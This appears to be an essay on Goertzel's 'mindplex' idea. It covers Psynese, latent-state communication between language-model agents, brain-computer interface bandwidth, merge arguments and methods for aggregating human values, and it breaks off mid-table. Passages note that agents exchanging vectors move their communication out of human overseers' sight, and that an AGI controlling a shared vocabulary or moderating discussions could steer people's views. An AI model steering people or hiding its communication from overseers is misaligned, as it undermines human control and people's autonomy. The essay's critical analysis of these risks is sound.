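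Goertzel thinks AI systems would understand each other much more easily in Psynese than people do in human language. They wouldn't have to turn a network into a sequence of words and then parse it. They could also point directly to the Atom they mean instead of using words like "it" and "this". Some ambiguity would remain, but resolving it would take much less effort. He accepts that many concepts are private and would be hard to translate, though he expects systems to get better at this with practice.

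### Giving the server a mind

Good communication doesn't by itself turn a community into a mindplex. Goertzel thought a collective mind might develop spontaneously among Novamentes that used Psynese, but he didn't know enough about how they would behave to be sure. He proposed to build one deliberately by giving each vocabulary server feelings, goals and a full Novamente mind with its own theater.

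He gives two reasons why such a server would be the mind of the community. Its contents would be a kind of "nonlinear weighted average" of what is in the members' minds, and its actions would affect the members by changing the language they use. That influence would be very strong, because the members could hardly exchange complex ideas without the server and would come to think in Psynese at least as much as people think in language.

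I think these reasons are too weak.

The editor of a country's standard dictionary also works from what everybody writes and changes how people write. If the editor had political goals, most people would see the editor as a powerful individual rather than the mind of the nation. A promoted server would be much more tightly connected to its community, but Goertzel doesn't specify how tight the connection must be or how the average would weigh different members.

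Members benefit from having several servers, because a sender who can switch to another vocabulary is less dependent on any one server. But if each server has a mind, a community with five servers has five candidates for the collective mind, while a mindplex by definition has one theater at the collective level.

The 2013 version makes members less dependent on the server. They can query each other's minds directly, but the server is more efficient in a large community, much as dictionaries are more efficient than settling every disagreement about a word in person. Goertzel and colleagues also discuss "personality filtering", in which each member decides what to take from the shared pool and what to leave out to preserve its individuality. A member might routinely accept only knowledge that comes with very high confidence, which would let in facts but few opinions. Or it might accept only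 small networks of Atoms, which it can examine as it absorbs them. Goertzel and colleagues describe these policies as merely heuristic. The first is also easy to defeat if the server can assign high confidence to its own opinions.

### The same arrangement with people

If the members were people, the mediating AGI would take the server's place. Goertzel says the people would remain independent minds, as the Novamentes would, while the AGI continually nudged their thoughts and communications through their shared language.

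Doctors already face something like this when they want an insurer to pay for a treatment. They have to choose a diagnosis from a standard list, even if nothing on it quite fits the patient. They can add a note, much as the Novamente in the example attaches its own definition of "dangerous", but notes take time to write and the insurer's software may not process them. In a global mindplex, the shared vocabulary would cover far more of life, and an AGI with its own goals would be revising it.

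People would be at one disadvantage to Novamentes because they can't easily attach precise definitions to their words. But they have languages that the AGI doesn't control, and could keep talking to one another if they stopped using its databases.

This advantage would shrink if the AGI's terms spread into ordinary speech. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an early form of this, in which the vocabulary of language models is feeding back into human speech and writing and narrowing the range of words and concepts. This didn't require anyone to give the models goals. Goertzel expects human communication to become more like Psynese if people can one day send thoughts directly to computers.

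### What happened to Psynese

Goertzel described Psynese in 2003, but in 2012 he and Pitt still called it "yet unimplemented". They wanted it partly for safety. If a society of AGIs shares roughly the same ethics, its members could correct one that starts to go wrong, and this would be easier if they could inspect each other's minds. A system like Cyc would be the easiest to inspect because it stores its knowledge as explicit logical statements in a standard vocabulary, but most AGI researchers doubt that a fully explicit system can reach advanced AGI. OpenCog mixes explicit logic with something closer to a neural network, so a society of OpenCog systems would need a translator such as Psynese. Goertzel and Pitt also concede that mutual inspection would not protect against an AGI that suddenly became far more powerful than the rest.

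The 2013 book proposes modest first uses. Two systems could learn language differently, one from experience and the other with hand-built grammar tools, and then share what they know. Another system could hold the collective knowledge of many virtual pets.

OpenCog's GitHub page features the database that stores Atoms and a server that makes it available over a network, but doesn't mention Psynese. Programs that use the same database already share a set of concepts, so they don't have the translation problem that Psynese was meant to solve. The project has since abandoned its old attention and logic subsystems. SingularityNET is developing a successor called Hyperon, but it isn't clear whether Hyperon will revive Psynese.

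### Language models that exchange internal states

Researchers have recently returned to the problem using language models. Agents built from these models normally send each other text, which they produce one token, or piece of a word, at a time. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of the alternatives, estimates that a token carries about 15 bits of information and that the vectors inside a model can hold roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. For example, a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 65,000 bits. However, a receiver may use very little of that capacity.

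#### Sending a cache

When a language model reads a prompt, it computes numbers for every token at each of its layers and stores them in a "KV-cache", which it consults as it writes. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, used this store as the message. Two models read the same question, and a small trained network called a fuser adds information from the sender's cache to the receiver's:

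new cache = receiver's cache + fuser(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

A gate at each layer determines whether the addition is included. Training changes only the fuser and its gates, not the two models.

One preliminary experiment bears on Goertzel's copying problem. A model read some worked examples followed by a question, and the researchers then deleted the part of the cache that held the examples. The model scored 62.3 percent, compared with 58.4 percent when it read only the question and 63.4 percent when it kept the examples. The question's part of the cache therefore preserved about four-fifths of the benefit of the examples. Because an item in a language model's cache carries some of its context, a sender can convey part of that context without sending everything connected to the item.

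But the item is still in the sender's private format. Fu and colleagues found that the caches of two models from the same family were far apart until a trained network translated one into the other's format.

With that translation, a small receiver scored 52.6 percent on the OpenBookQA science test, compared with 39.2 percent on its own and 44.0 percent when the sender helped it in text. On a general-knowledge test, translation beat text by only about two percentage points, but the exchange took 0.4 seconds instead of 1.5.

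Most of this improvement may not come from sharing thoughts between different models. When Fu and colleagues used the same model as both sender and receiver, they still got roughly 70 to 88 percent of the gain over a receiver that had only been given extra training. The rest came from the second model processing the question differently.

The receiver's own thoughts were also essential. When the researchers replaced the receiver's cache with the translated one instead of adding to it, average accuracy fell to 20.7 percent, which is worse than guessing on four-option questions. A sender can do harm even when the receiver keeps its cache. In one accounting problem, the receiver answered correctly alone but incorrectly after the sender passed on its misreading of the problem.

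Each fuser connects one sender to one receiver, so ten models would need 90 fusers to communicate in every direction. Fu and colleagues also tried translating every sender's cache into a common format that each receiver learns to read, which is the closest their work comes to a shared vocabulary. Ten models would then need only 20 translators. In a small trial with two senders and two receivers, the common format worked well, although adding the weaker sender to the stronger one made almost no difference.

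#### Sorting shared thoughts from private ones

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built something closer to a vocabulary server in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*. Their system collects the internal states of all the agents, and a trained encoder converts them into one set of numbers, called latent thoughts. The system also estimates which thoughts influence which agents.

In one example, two agents consider how to get to the airport. One chooses a car because it is fast and can carry luggage, and the other chooses a train because it is fast and punctual. Speed is a shared thought, while luggage and punctuality are private. The system weights each thought by how many agents share it and inserts the relevant ones as vectors before an agent's next response.

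Zheng and colleagues prove that such a system can separate shared thoughts from private ones and identify which agents hold them. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agents' states preserve all the information in the underlying thoughts, which is hard to check in a real language model.

In the main experiments, three agents debated math problems over two rounds. One small model reached 93 percent on a set of competition problems, compared with 75.8 percent for a method that gives the agents specialized training and has them debate in text. Most gains were smaller, and on grade-school problems one of the five models did slightly worse than with the text method.

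The routing rule sends an agent only the thoughts that already influence its own state. The agent that chose the train could learn that speed matters to both agents, but it would have to get the thought about luggage from the text messages they still exchange. Psynese, however, was meant to convey this kind of unfamiliar thought.

#### Does the content get across?

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether hidden messages carry specific content between models that refine a whole text over several passes, or whether the receiver improves just because it gets extra input. Removing, mismatching or replacing the message changed the receiver's output in the predicted direction, so specific content did get across. The agents needed an adapter trained for the task. They had to exchange messages in two stages when one agent's work depended on an earlier message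 from the other, but a single late message was better when each could work on its own evidence separately.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a similar audit with less consistent results. It separated the effect of receiving any message from the effect of the message's content, and found that these effects could switch between helping and hurting as model size changed.

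Some systems avoid training a translator. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents one that transfers working memory between agents without loss and is faster and more accurate than systems whose agents communicate in text. But different models may encode information differently, as *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. The transferred memory is useful only if the receiver can read the sender's format, which is much easier to arrange among copies of one model than among the varied members of a mindplex.

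Direct exchange is also hard for people to follow, because interpreting vectors requires special tools. Text is slow, but anyone can read it. According to *Beyond tokens*, the field has compromised by using text where humans need to oversee the work and vectors for intermediate messages between agents. In a mindplex of humans and AI, this would leave the human members out of much of the thinking. Psynese would be somewhat easier to inspect because its links are explicit, although most of its concepts would have no names in English.

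#### Is any of this a mindplex?

None of these systems meets Goertzel's second condition, that the collective level have a powerful control system and an active theater of its own. *Cache-to-Cache* uses one model to improve another's answer, with no collective level above them. Zheng and colleagues' system comes closer, because it gathers material from every agent in one place and sends some of it back, as a theater would. But it computes its latent thoughts from scratch each round, has no goals, follows a fixed rule about what to send where, and has no way to decide what the group should think about next.

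An engineer could supply what is missing as Goertzel suggested, by putting an AI agent with its own memory and goals in charge of the shared space. It would then be hard to tell whether that agent was the group's mind or just its most powerful member.

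## How human brains would be connected

Two language models can swap internal states because engineers can read and overwrite every number inside them, but nobody has that kind of access to a brain. In 2003, Goertzel thought that hardware letting human thought and computation interact directly would very likely arrive within the next hundred years. He cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimate that such hardware would mature between 2040 and 2060.

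A brain-computer interface reads signals from a brain, writes signals into it, or does both. To connect two people, a machine has to read from one brain and write into the other. Researchers have already done this in a very simple form.

### One yes or no, from brain to brain

Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018), in *BrainNet*, linked people in groups of three to play a simplified version of Tetris. The only decision was whether to turn a falling block upside down so that it would fill a gap. Two "senders" could see the gap. The "receiver", who made the move, could not. All three sat in separate rooms, and each message took the following path:

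1. A sender decides whether the block should turn, then concentrates on one of two lights. The "yes" light flashes 17 times a second and the "no" light 15 times.
2. Electrodes on the sender's scalp pick up the rhythm that the light produces in the brain. Software compares the two frequencies for ten seconds and takes the one that wins more often as the answer.
3. The answer travels over the internet to the receiver's computer.
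4. A magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head gives a pulse lasting a thousandth of a second. For "yes", the pulse is strong enough to make the receiver see a flash of light that isn't there, called a phosphene. For "no", it is too weak to do so. The other sender's answer follows eight seconds later, because safety rules limit how often the coil can fire.
5. The receiver decides, and answers with the same kind of flashing lights.

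The senders then saw what the receiver had done, and everyone repeated the steps so the group could correct a mistake.

Most of the information is lost before any equipment is involved. A sender might feel sure or doubtful, or notice something odd about the block, but can send only a yes or a no. More is lost at the electrodes, since the skull blurs the signal and the software needs ten seconds to identify a single answer reliably. Sending the answer over the internet loses practically nothing. The receiver knows that the flash means "turn the block" only because the researchers said so beforehand. Unlike AI systems that use Psynese, two brains have no vocabulary server to consult.

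The groups made the right move in 81.25 percent of trials on average, or 13 out of 16. Researchers often convert a result like this into bits with a standard formula:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

N is the number of options and P is the probability of getting the right one. The first term is what an error-free choice would convey, and the other two subtract for mistakes. The formula assumes that all options are equally likely and that errors fall evenly on the wrong ones. For BrainNet, N is 2 and P is 0.8125:

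B = 1 − 0.243 − 0.453 ≈ 0.30 bits

Each trial took at least 56 seconds, because each of its two rounds included ten seconds for the senders, eight between the pulses and ten for the receiver. That works out to about 0.005 bits per second, or one bit every three minutes.

This slightly understates the equipment's performance, because Jiang and colleagues made one sender in each group unreliable by forcing that sender's message to be wrong in 10 of the 16 trials. They also measured how much each sender's decisions had in common with the receiver's, on a scale where 1 bit per round is perfect. The reliable senders scored 0.336 and the unreliable ones 0.051. Even a reliable sender therefore conveyed only about a hundredth of a bit per second.

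The receivers learned to follow the reliable sender, which Jiang and colleagues see as a step toward a "social network" of brains. But the learning also relied on ordinary screens. A prompt showed whose answer was arriving, and after each trial everyone saw whether the move had worked. Without seeing the result, a receiver would have had little basis for deciding which sender to believe. Members of a mindplex would also need a way to check what arrives over the link against something outside it.

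*Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) still uses BrainNet as an example of linked brains, and predicts that the next generation of mobile networks will help make an "Internet of Brains" practical. A faster network would not have helped BrainNet, which sent one bit at a time with seconds between bits.

### Reading signals out

Implants work much better than electrodes on the scalp, but they still observe very little of the brain. Aleph, a company working on a rival method, estimates in its post *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 percent of it. That is enough to move a cursor, because the relevant signals are available in one small area, the motor cortex, but thoughts involve much more of the brain.

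Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a disc of Noland Arbaugh's skull so that a robot could sew threads of electrodes into his motor cortex. Arbaugh, who was paralyzed below the neck, could then move a cursor by intending to move it. Two years later, 21 people were taking part in Neuralink's trials. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the normal range for a person using a mouse, and several participants have exceeded that range, one of them in his first week.

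The mouse figure depends on the test, however. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reported only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for a mouse. Brainfingers, which needs no surgery, reached 0.3 to 0.5. So Neuralink's users are roughly as fast as people with a mouse, a remarkable result for someone who can't move their hands, but small differences between scores from different tests mean little.

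Producing text is slower. In 2026 a participant in BrainGate, an academic research program, typed 110 characters a minute by attempting the finger movements, according to Live in the Future. English is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit, so this is about 1.8 bits per second. Decoding attempted speech is faster. A 2023 system reached 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second, but got nearly a quarter of the words wrong with a large vocabulary. In Neuralink's more recent VOICE trial, an implant turned imagined speech into sound instead of text, in the voice the patient had before falling ill (Myle, *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*).

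The implant company Paradromics reports a much higher figure of over 200 bits per second for its device, based on the company's own benchmark. This is the device's capacity, and it doesn't mean that anyone can express themselves at that speed.

Better decoding also raises the question of which signals a person means to send. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) found that imagined speech produces clearly detectable activity in the motor cortex, and they decoded imagined sentences in real time. They also detected some inner speech that participants did not mean to communicate, for instance while counting, and showed ways to stop an interface from decoding such speech by accident.

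Boxuan Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that a decoded signal becomes a person's own expression only once that person has selected and confirmed it. A word can be active in the brain as one of several candidates, and a person can prepare an action and then drop it. Waiting for confirmation makes an interface slower than its electrodes allow, but without it the interface will report some things that the person never decided to say.

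### Writing signals in

The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman considers writing to the brain a bigger problem than reading from it, according to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*. Researchers can train a decoder on a person's signals without knowing exactly what each neuron does. A stimulator disturbs many neurons at once, and the effect depends on how the rest of the brain responds. The eight-second safety interval between BrainNet's magnetic pulses by itself limits writing to about 0.13 bits per second.

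The most advanced results are in vision. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the start-up Science Corp received clearance in July 2026 to sell in Europe an eye implant that restores some sight to blind people. Tests of such implants measure how well people see rather than bits per second, so there is no good figure to compare with those for cursors and speech.

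Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would bypass the eye. A camera would send images to an implant that stimulates the visual cortex, producing phosphenes like the flashes in BrainNet. Musk said in June 2025 that the first human implant was six to twelve months away. Loupia (2026) reports in *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* that by November 2026 he was describing the device as ready and waiting for regulators. On December 3 he called the first implant imminent. The US drug regulator gave Blindsight "breakthrough" status in 2024, but zhangguanghua (2026) notes in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* that this only speeds up the review.

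Even excellent artificial vision would be a long way from sharing thoughts, because it delivers a picture that the person still has to interpret like any other. Skills would be harder still to transfer. Boxuan Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into somebody else. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, which differ from the pianist's. Stimulation might help a person learn faster, but the person would still have to practice. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge could be written into a brain.

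### Ten bits per second

Even if engineers solved all of this and built a perfect link, the people at either end might still be slow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews nearly a century of measurements of human performance and concludes that people take in, choose and act on information at about 10 bits per second.

They calculate that an expert typing 120 words a minute, or two a second, conveys 10 bits per second, assuming five characters a word and one bit a character. Comfortable speech, at 160 words a minute, comes to about 13 bits per second.

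Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason. In one contest, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study one of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, a rate of 12 bits per second, and about as long again to turn the cube. If the hands were the limit, studying the cube should have been much faster than turning it. The color-sensing cells in a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister can't fully explain the gap, but part of the reason is that the senses process many things in parallel while deliberate thought handles one at a time.

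| Activity | Bits per second | Based on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrainNet, whole trial | 0.005 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Pointing with Brainfingers | 0.3–0.5 | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* |
| Typing through an implant (2026) | 1.8 | Live in the Future |
| Attempted speech through an implant (2023) | 5, before subtracting errors | Zheng and Meister |
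| Cursor control, fastest Neuralink users (2026) | over 10 | Tesla North |
| Expert typing | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Ordinary speech | 13–39, depending on the method | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading | 28–45 | Zheng and Meister |

As the last rows suggest, 10 bits per second is a rough figure, and some activities run at three or four times that rate. Other estimates are lower. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimate that people can select and prioritize information at 3 to 4 bits per second. These differences are small compared with a gap of a factor of a hundred million.

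A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told *The New York Times* that it omits the unconscious control needed to stand and walk, though he accepted it for conscious tasks (Zimmer, 2024). In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle tries to quantify this control. He calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second if 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and update 10 times a second.

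But this counts every position the body could take as if the person had chosen it. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task, so they ignore how hard a typist presses each key. Their measure is more relevant to a collective mind, because people would need to share thoughts and decisions with it but not movements such as walking.

Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has an interest in high-capacity implants, makes two other, stronger points. A slow message can still require a detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to extract a few characters from a license plate. And people care about experience as well as decisions. A blind person who wants to see a child's face may not be satisfied with a spoken description, even if it supplies all the information needed to act. Both points support better medical implants, but they don't show that a healthy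 person has a fast stream of finished thoughts ready to transmit.

Such a stream might exist, since all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. Boxuan Jiang treats the speed of any inner stream as a question for experiments. But the fastest Neuralink users have so far reached only about 10 bits per second, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may not get around the limit.

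### The case for merging

Musk founded Neuralink partly to protect people from AI. He said in 2018 that its long-term purpose was to let humans be "symbiotic with AI", and that people had a "bandwidth problem" because communicating through fingers is too slow. On this view, AI will leave humans behind unless they become part of it, and the slow connection between them prevents this.

Zheng and Meister call the premise about bandwidth "the Musk illusion". A person could think any of a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as if all of them are already in mind. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone can already handle.

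Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also presents merging as a way to survive. He wrote in 2017 that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario" once AI surpasses humans. At the TED conference in 2026, D. Scott Phoenix argued instead that people will get brain chips because colleagues who already have them will be hard to compete with, according to an article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). He expects some people to hold out for a while, as some did with smartphones, and then give in.

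Phoenix may well be right about why people would merge, but the argument gives little reason to think that merging would make them safer. Pressure from employers and rivals would favor implants that make people more productive, and those might include implants that do most of the wearer's thinking. If people adopt implants because they would lose too much by refusing, it is also hard to treat the result as humanity's considered choice.

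Companies' achievements so far are medical. Neuralink's implant lets paralyzed people use computers and robotic arms, and the company is working on speech. Its plans include the Blindsight vision implant, restoring movement to paralyzed limbs, and an implant with three times the present capability, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*. None of this merges a mind with an AI. Arbaugh's implant sends movement commands to a computer, and he uses any chatbot through that computer, as everyone else does, although Vance describes him as having AI fused into his brain.

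Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 it announced funding from investors including OpenAI and described a research program. It wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to send information in and out with ultrasound, without implants in brain tissue. The company hopes to combine human and artificial intelligence eventually, but it would first have to show that the method works.

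### Why a faster link need not mean shared control

A wider connection carries more information both into and out of the brain, but the two directions aren't equal. People already read three or four times as fast as they type. They also have to choose deliberately what to send out, while incoming signals can sometimes bypass deliberate choice.

In the first brain-to-brain experiment in humans, in 2013, researchers detected one person's intention to move and stimulated another person's motor cortex, the area that controls movement, to complete the task. In BrainNet, the receiver instead saw a flash and then decided how to respond, which gave them a chance to disagree that the receiver in 2013 didn't have.

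Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers connected several rats' brains through implants and used them to solve computing problems, including forecasting the weather from airport data. The rats did not know that they were forecasting the weather or working together. They had no say in the result their brains helped produce, and the same could in principle happen to people in a collective.

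AI adds to the imbalance because it can fill in whatever the person leaves out. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralyzed person could say "sip beer" and let a robot work out the movements. This is convenient and a fair reply to the claim that people need more bandwidth. But Angle objects that people lose agency when they hand most of an action to an AI copilot, and the loss grows with the importance of the task. If an AI drafts eight plans of a thousand words each and a person picks one, the person has contributed 3 bits to a plan that contains about 5,000.

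Counting bits can also understate a person's control. Pressing a stop button conveys only one bit, but that bit can outweigh everything the AI has written if the machine has to obey. Control depends on who draws up the options, whether the person understands them, and whether the person's answer is binding. Someone with a keyboard could therefore have much more control than someone with an implant, so the members' share of the decisions needs to be measured separately from the number of bits they send.

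An implant could even reduce a person's control over their choices by changing their mental state. Doctors already use brain stimulation to treat some disorders, and researchers are studying devices that adjust the stimulation in response to brain activity. If a collective could adjust how calm or eager its members feel, it could get them to agree to a proposal without changing the proposal itself.

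### Surgery as the price of survival

The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a simpler objection in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that if people need brain surgery just to survive a threat from their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere.

Connecting brains may not require surgery. Aleph has produced a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living human brain by sending ultrasound through the skull, and hopes to infer brain activity from changes in blood flow. Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million for similar ultrasound technology (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*). Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, whose planned interface would use nanoparticles that people snort (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Aleph's image is a real achievement, but it shows the brain's anatomy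 rather than its activity. Turning this kind of imaging into a fast link would be difficult because blood flow takes seconds to respond to neural activity.

Russell's point still applies if the connection uses inhaled nanoparticles. Somebody would still have chosen to build a threat that people can escape only by inhaling them, and not building it would also protect people who refuse.

People don't need new hardware to connect to AI, because text and voice already connect them at close to the speed of deliberate thought. Goertzel's first route to a mindplex can use this ordinary communication, so people can try it now without surgery.

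If a keyboard is nearly as good as an implant, most of Musk's argument fails, because people who use chatbots every day already have most of the connection that was supposed to keep them safe. Any protection a mindplex offers would have to come from how the AI combines what people tell it and whether it has to act on the result.

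## How many people's aims would become the collective's aim

An AI at the center of a mindplex would hear from billions of people who want incompatible things, and it would need a way to turn their wishes into goals it can act on. Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Pitt proposed three methods between 2004 and 2012. The methods differ in how far the resulting goals may depart from what people say they want, and in who combines the wishes.

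### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man named Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is actually in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI program to extend this idea to all of humanity. The program would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where these wishes agree.

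Goertzel and Pitt give the example of Bob Jones, who often strongly wants to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. The program would leave killing Martians out of Bob's contribution because the person Bob hopes to become would reject it.

Yudkowsky suggests that coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. The program would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. Yudkowsky was already revising these rules when he published them, partly because it is hard to compromise later on removing a rule that requires compromise.

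The caution is sensible, but people would have trouble checking the extrapolation. Yudkowsky himself says nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI, which could predict the person much better than a politician could.

Yudkowsky described a Fred who decides to murder Steve but would be horrified by this if he were wiser. Goertzel was not reassured, and in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) he changed the murder to a marriage. Suppose the AI finds that Fred wants to marry Susie because she reminds him of his mother, and that a wiser Fred would be disgusted. Few people would want an AI to act on that discovery. Goertzel argues that outgrowing an illusion is part of Fred's life, and that an AI that acts on the wiser Fred's judgment takes that experience away from him.

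### The closest consistent set of values

Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition, takes people's goals and beliefs as they are. An optimization program searches for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold.
- Evidence supports its beliefs.

Goertzel's method also drops Bob's wish to kill Martians, but this time because presumably few people share it, and a summary of human values is more compact and consistent without it. The method gives no special weight to Bob's hope of becoming nonviolent. If most people hated Martians, the program might well keep the wish. Goertzel accepts that his method would keep more of humanity's bad side than Yudkowsky's would.

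Goertzel thought that people could already build a simple prototype in 2010, but they would have to settle many details first, including what kind of average to use. For example, suppose that ten people's views lie on a scale from 0 to 10, with nine people at 0 and one at 10. If the program considers only similarity, it might look for the point x that minimizes

9|x|ᵖ + |10 − x|ᵖ

With p = 1, the answer is 0 and the dissenter has no effect. With p = 2, the answer is 1. As p becomes very large, the answer approaches 5, so one person counts as much as the other nine together. Goertzel considers the freedom to choose p an advantage, since different groups could argue for different settings. But whoever chooses p also decides how much a minority counts, and has to do so before the program can calculate what humanity wants.

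The criteria also leave out how much each goal matters to the person who holds it, as a reader, Ed Porter, pointed out in a comment on Goertzel's post. Yudkowsky's method is at least meant to take this into account.

### Letting people do the blending

By 2012, Goertzel and Pitt thought that the word "aggregated" made people think of an average, so they renamed the idea coherent blended volition. A blend combines the most essential elements of different views into something new. The people whose views are blended have to agree that it keeps enough of their own.

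The larger change is that people now do the combining, with help from network tools. Goertzel and Pitt think collaboration is a better way to define human values than leaving it to an optimization program. They also see no strong reason to expect that humanity's wishes would converge if a program extrapolated them.

Goertzel and Pitt don't say what would happen to Bob under this method, but he might meet people who would be happy to have Martian neighbors and imagine with them, in detail, what would follow an attack or a treaty. He might then realize that he mostly wants to be safe. The group could agree on strong defenses and a ban on attacking first, and Bob could accept that this preserves what matters to him. If he insisted that the killing was essential, no blend could include him, and Goertzel and Pitt give no rule for what the group should do then.

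They suggest several practical ways to find a blend of people's aims. Researchers could ask people online about their values and record their reactions to real and imagined ethical problems. The public can also write together. In 2007, for example, the New Zealand Police used a wiki to let people help draft a new Policing Act. However, people online mostly meet others who agree with them, and short posts discourage them from explaining their views.

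Goertzel and Pitt therefore put more hope in having opponents explore possible futures together, a method that helped South Africans find a peaceful way out of apartheid. Working through concrete situations builds trust and can produce ideas that neither side had before.

An AGI could moderate such discussions on a large scale. It might remove insults, choose participants who disagree, summarize their views and identify conflicts for the next round. It could even make routine decisions from a profile of each person's beliefs, as long as people could step in on contentious issues. A program would then again do much of the combining of people's views, because a moderator that summarizes views also decides which parts of each are essential, even if it never tries to persuade anyone.

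### The Habermas Machine

People have speculated about AI mediators much more than they have tested them, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. The landmark test is by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and ran experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. A typical discussion took about 15 minutes:

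1. Five people each privately write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements for the group. Another model predicts how each person would rank them, and a simulated election picks which ones to show.
3. The people rank these statements, and each person privately criticizes the winner.
4. The machine writes revised statements using the criticism. The people rank them again, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

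In a separate experiment with 75 groups, one member of each group competed with the machine to write statements and earned a bonus if the group preferred theirs. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56 percent of the time. The human writers were not professional mediators, and outside raters saw no significant difference in how fairly the human and machine statements summarized people's opinions.

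The effect on the participants' own views is more relevant to a mindplex. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. Discussions with the machine raised this score by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement didn't change when people only read and rated each other's opinions. It seemed to rise when human mediators wrote the winning statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

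The statements gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. Minorities made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people's own views shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The larger side grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, and the smaller side in 20 to 26 percent.

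Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit didn't change.

The machine combines parts of Goertzel's two methods. Its simulated election resembles aggregated volition, since a program works out what would suit everyone. The critiques let people object for themselves, as in blended volition. The machine does not estimate what wiser versions of the participants would want.

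These are good results for an hour's work, but the groups were small and their statements weren't binding. Endorsing a statement is much easier than giving up a share of a budget. Tessler and colleagues also note that people may endorse a statement they don't fully agree with because they think the process was fair.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, did study scarce resources, though with simulated users. They ran each of their 77 scenarios several times, sometimes with a single AI agent serving all the users and sometimes with a separate agent for each user. The separate agents could message each other. Each request was easy enough for current models, so differences in the results mostly reflect coordination.

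The single agent did better in all four settings. The table gives Claude Opus 5's results in three of them, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The last column shows the results when the researchers gave the separate agents a leader or stricter instructions.

| What the users share | One agent for everyone | Separate agents | Separate agents with a leader or stricter instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
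| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for 4 or 8 users, but not for 16 |
| A queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| A clinic's appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

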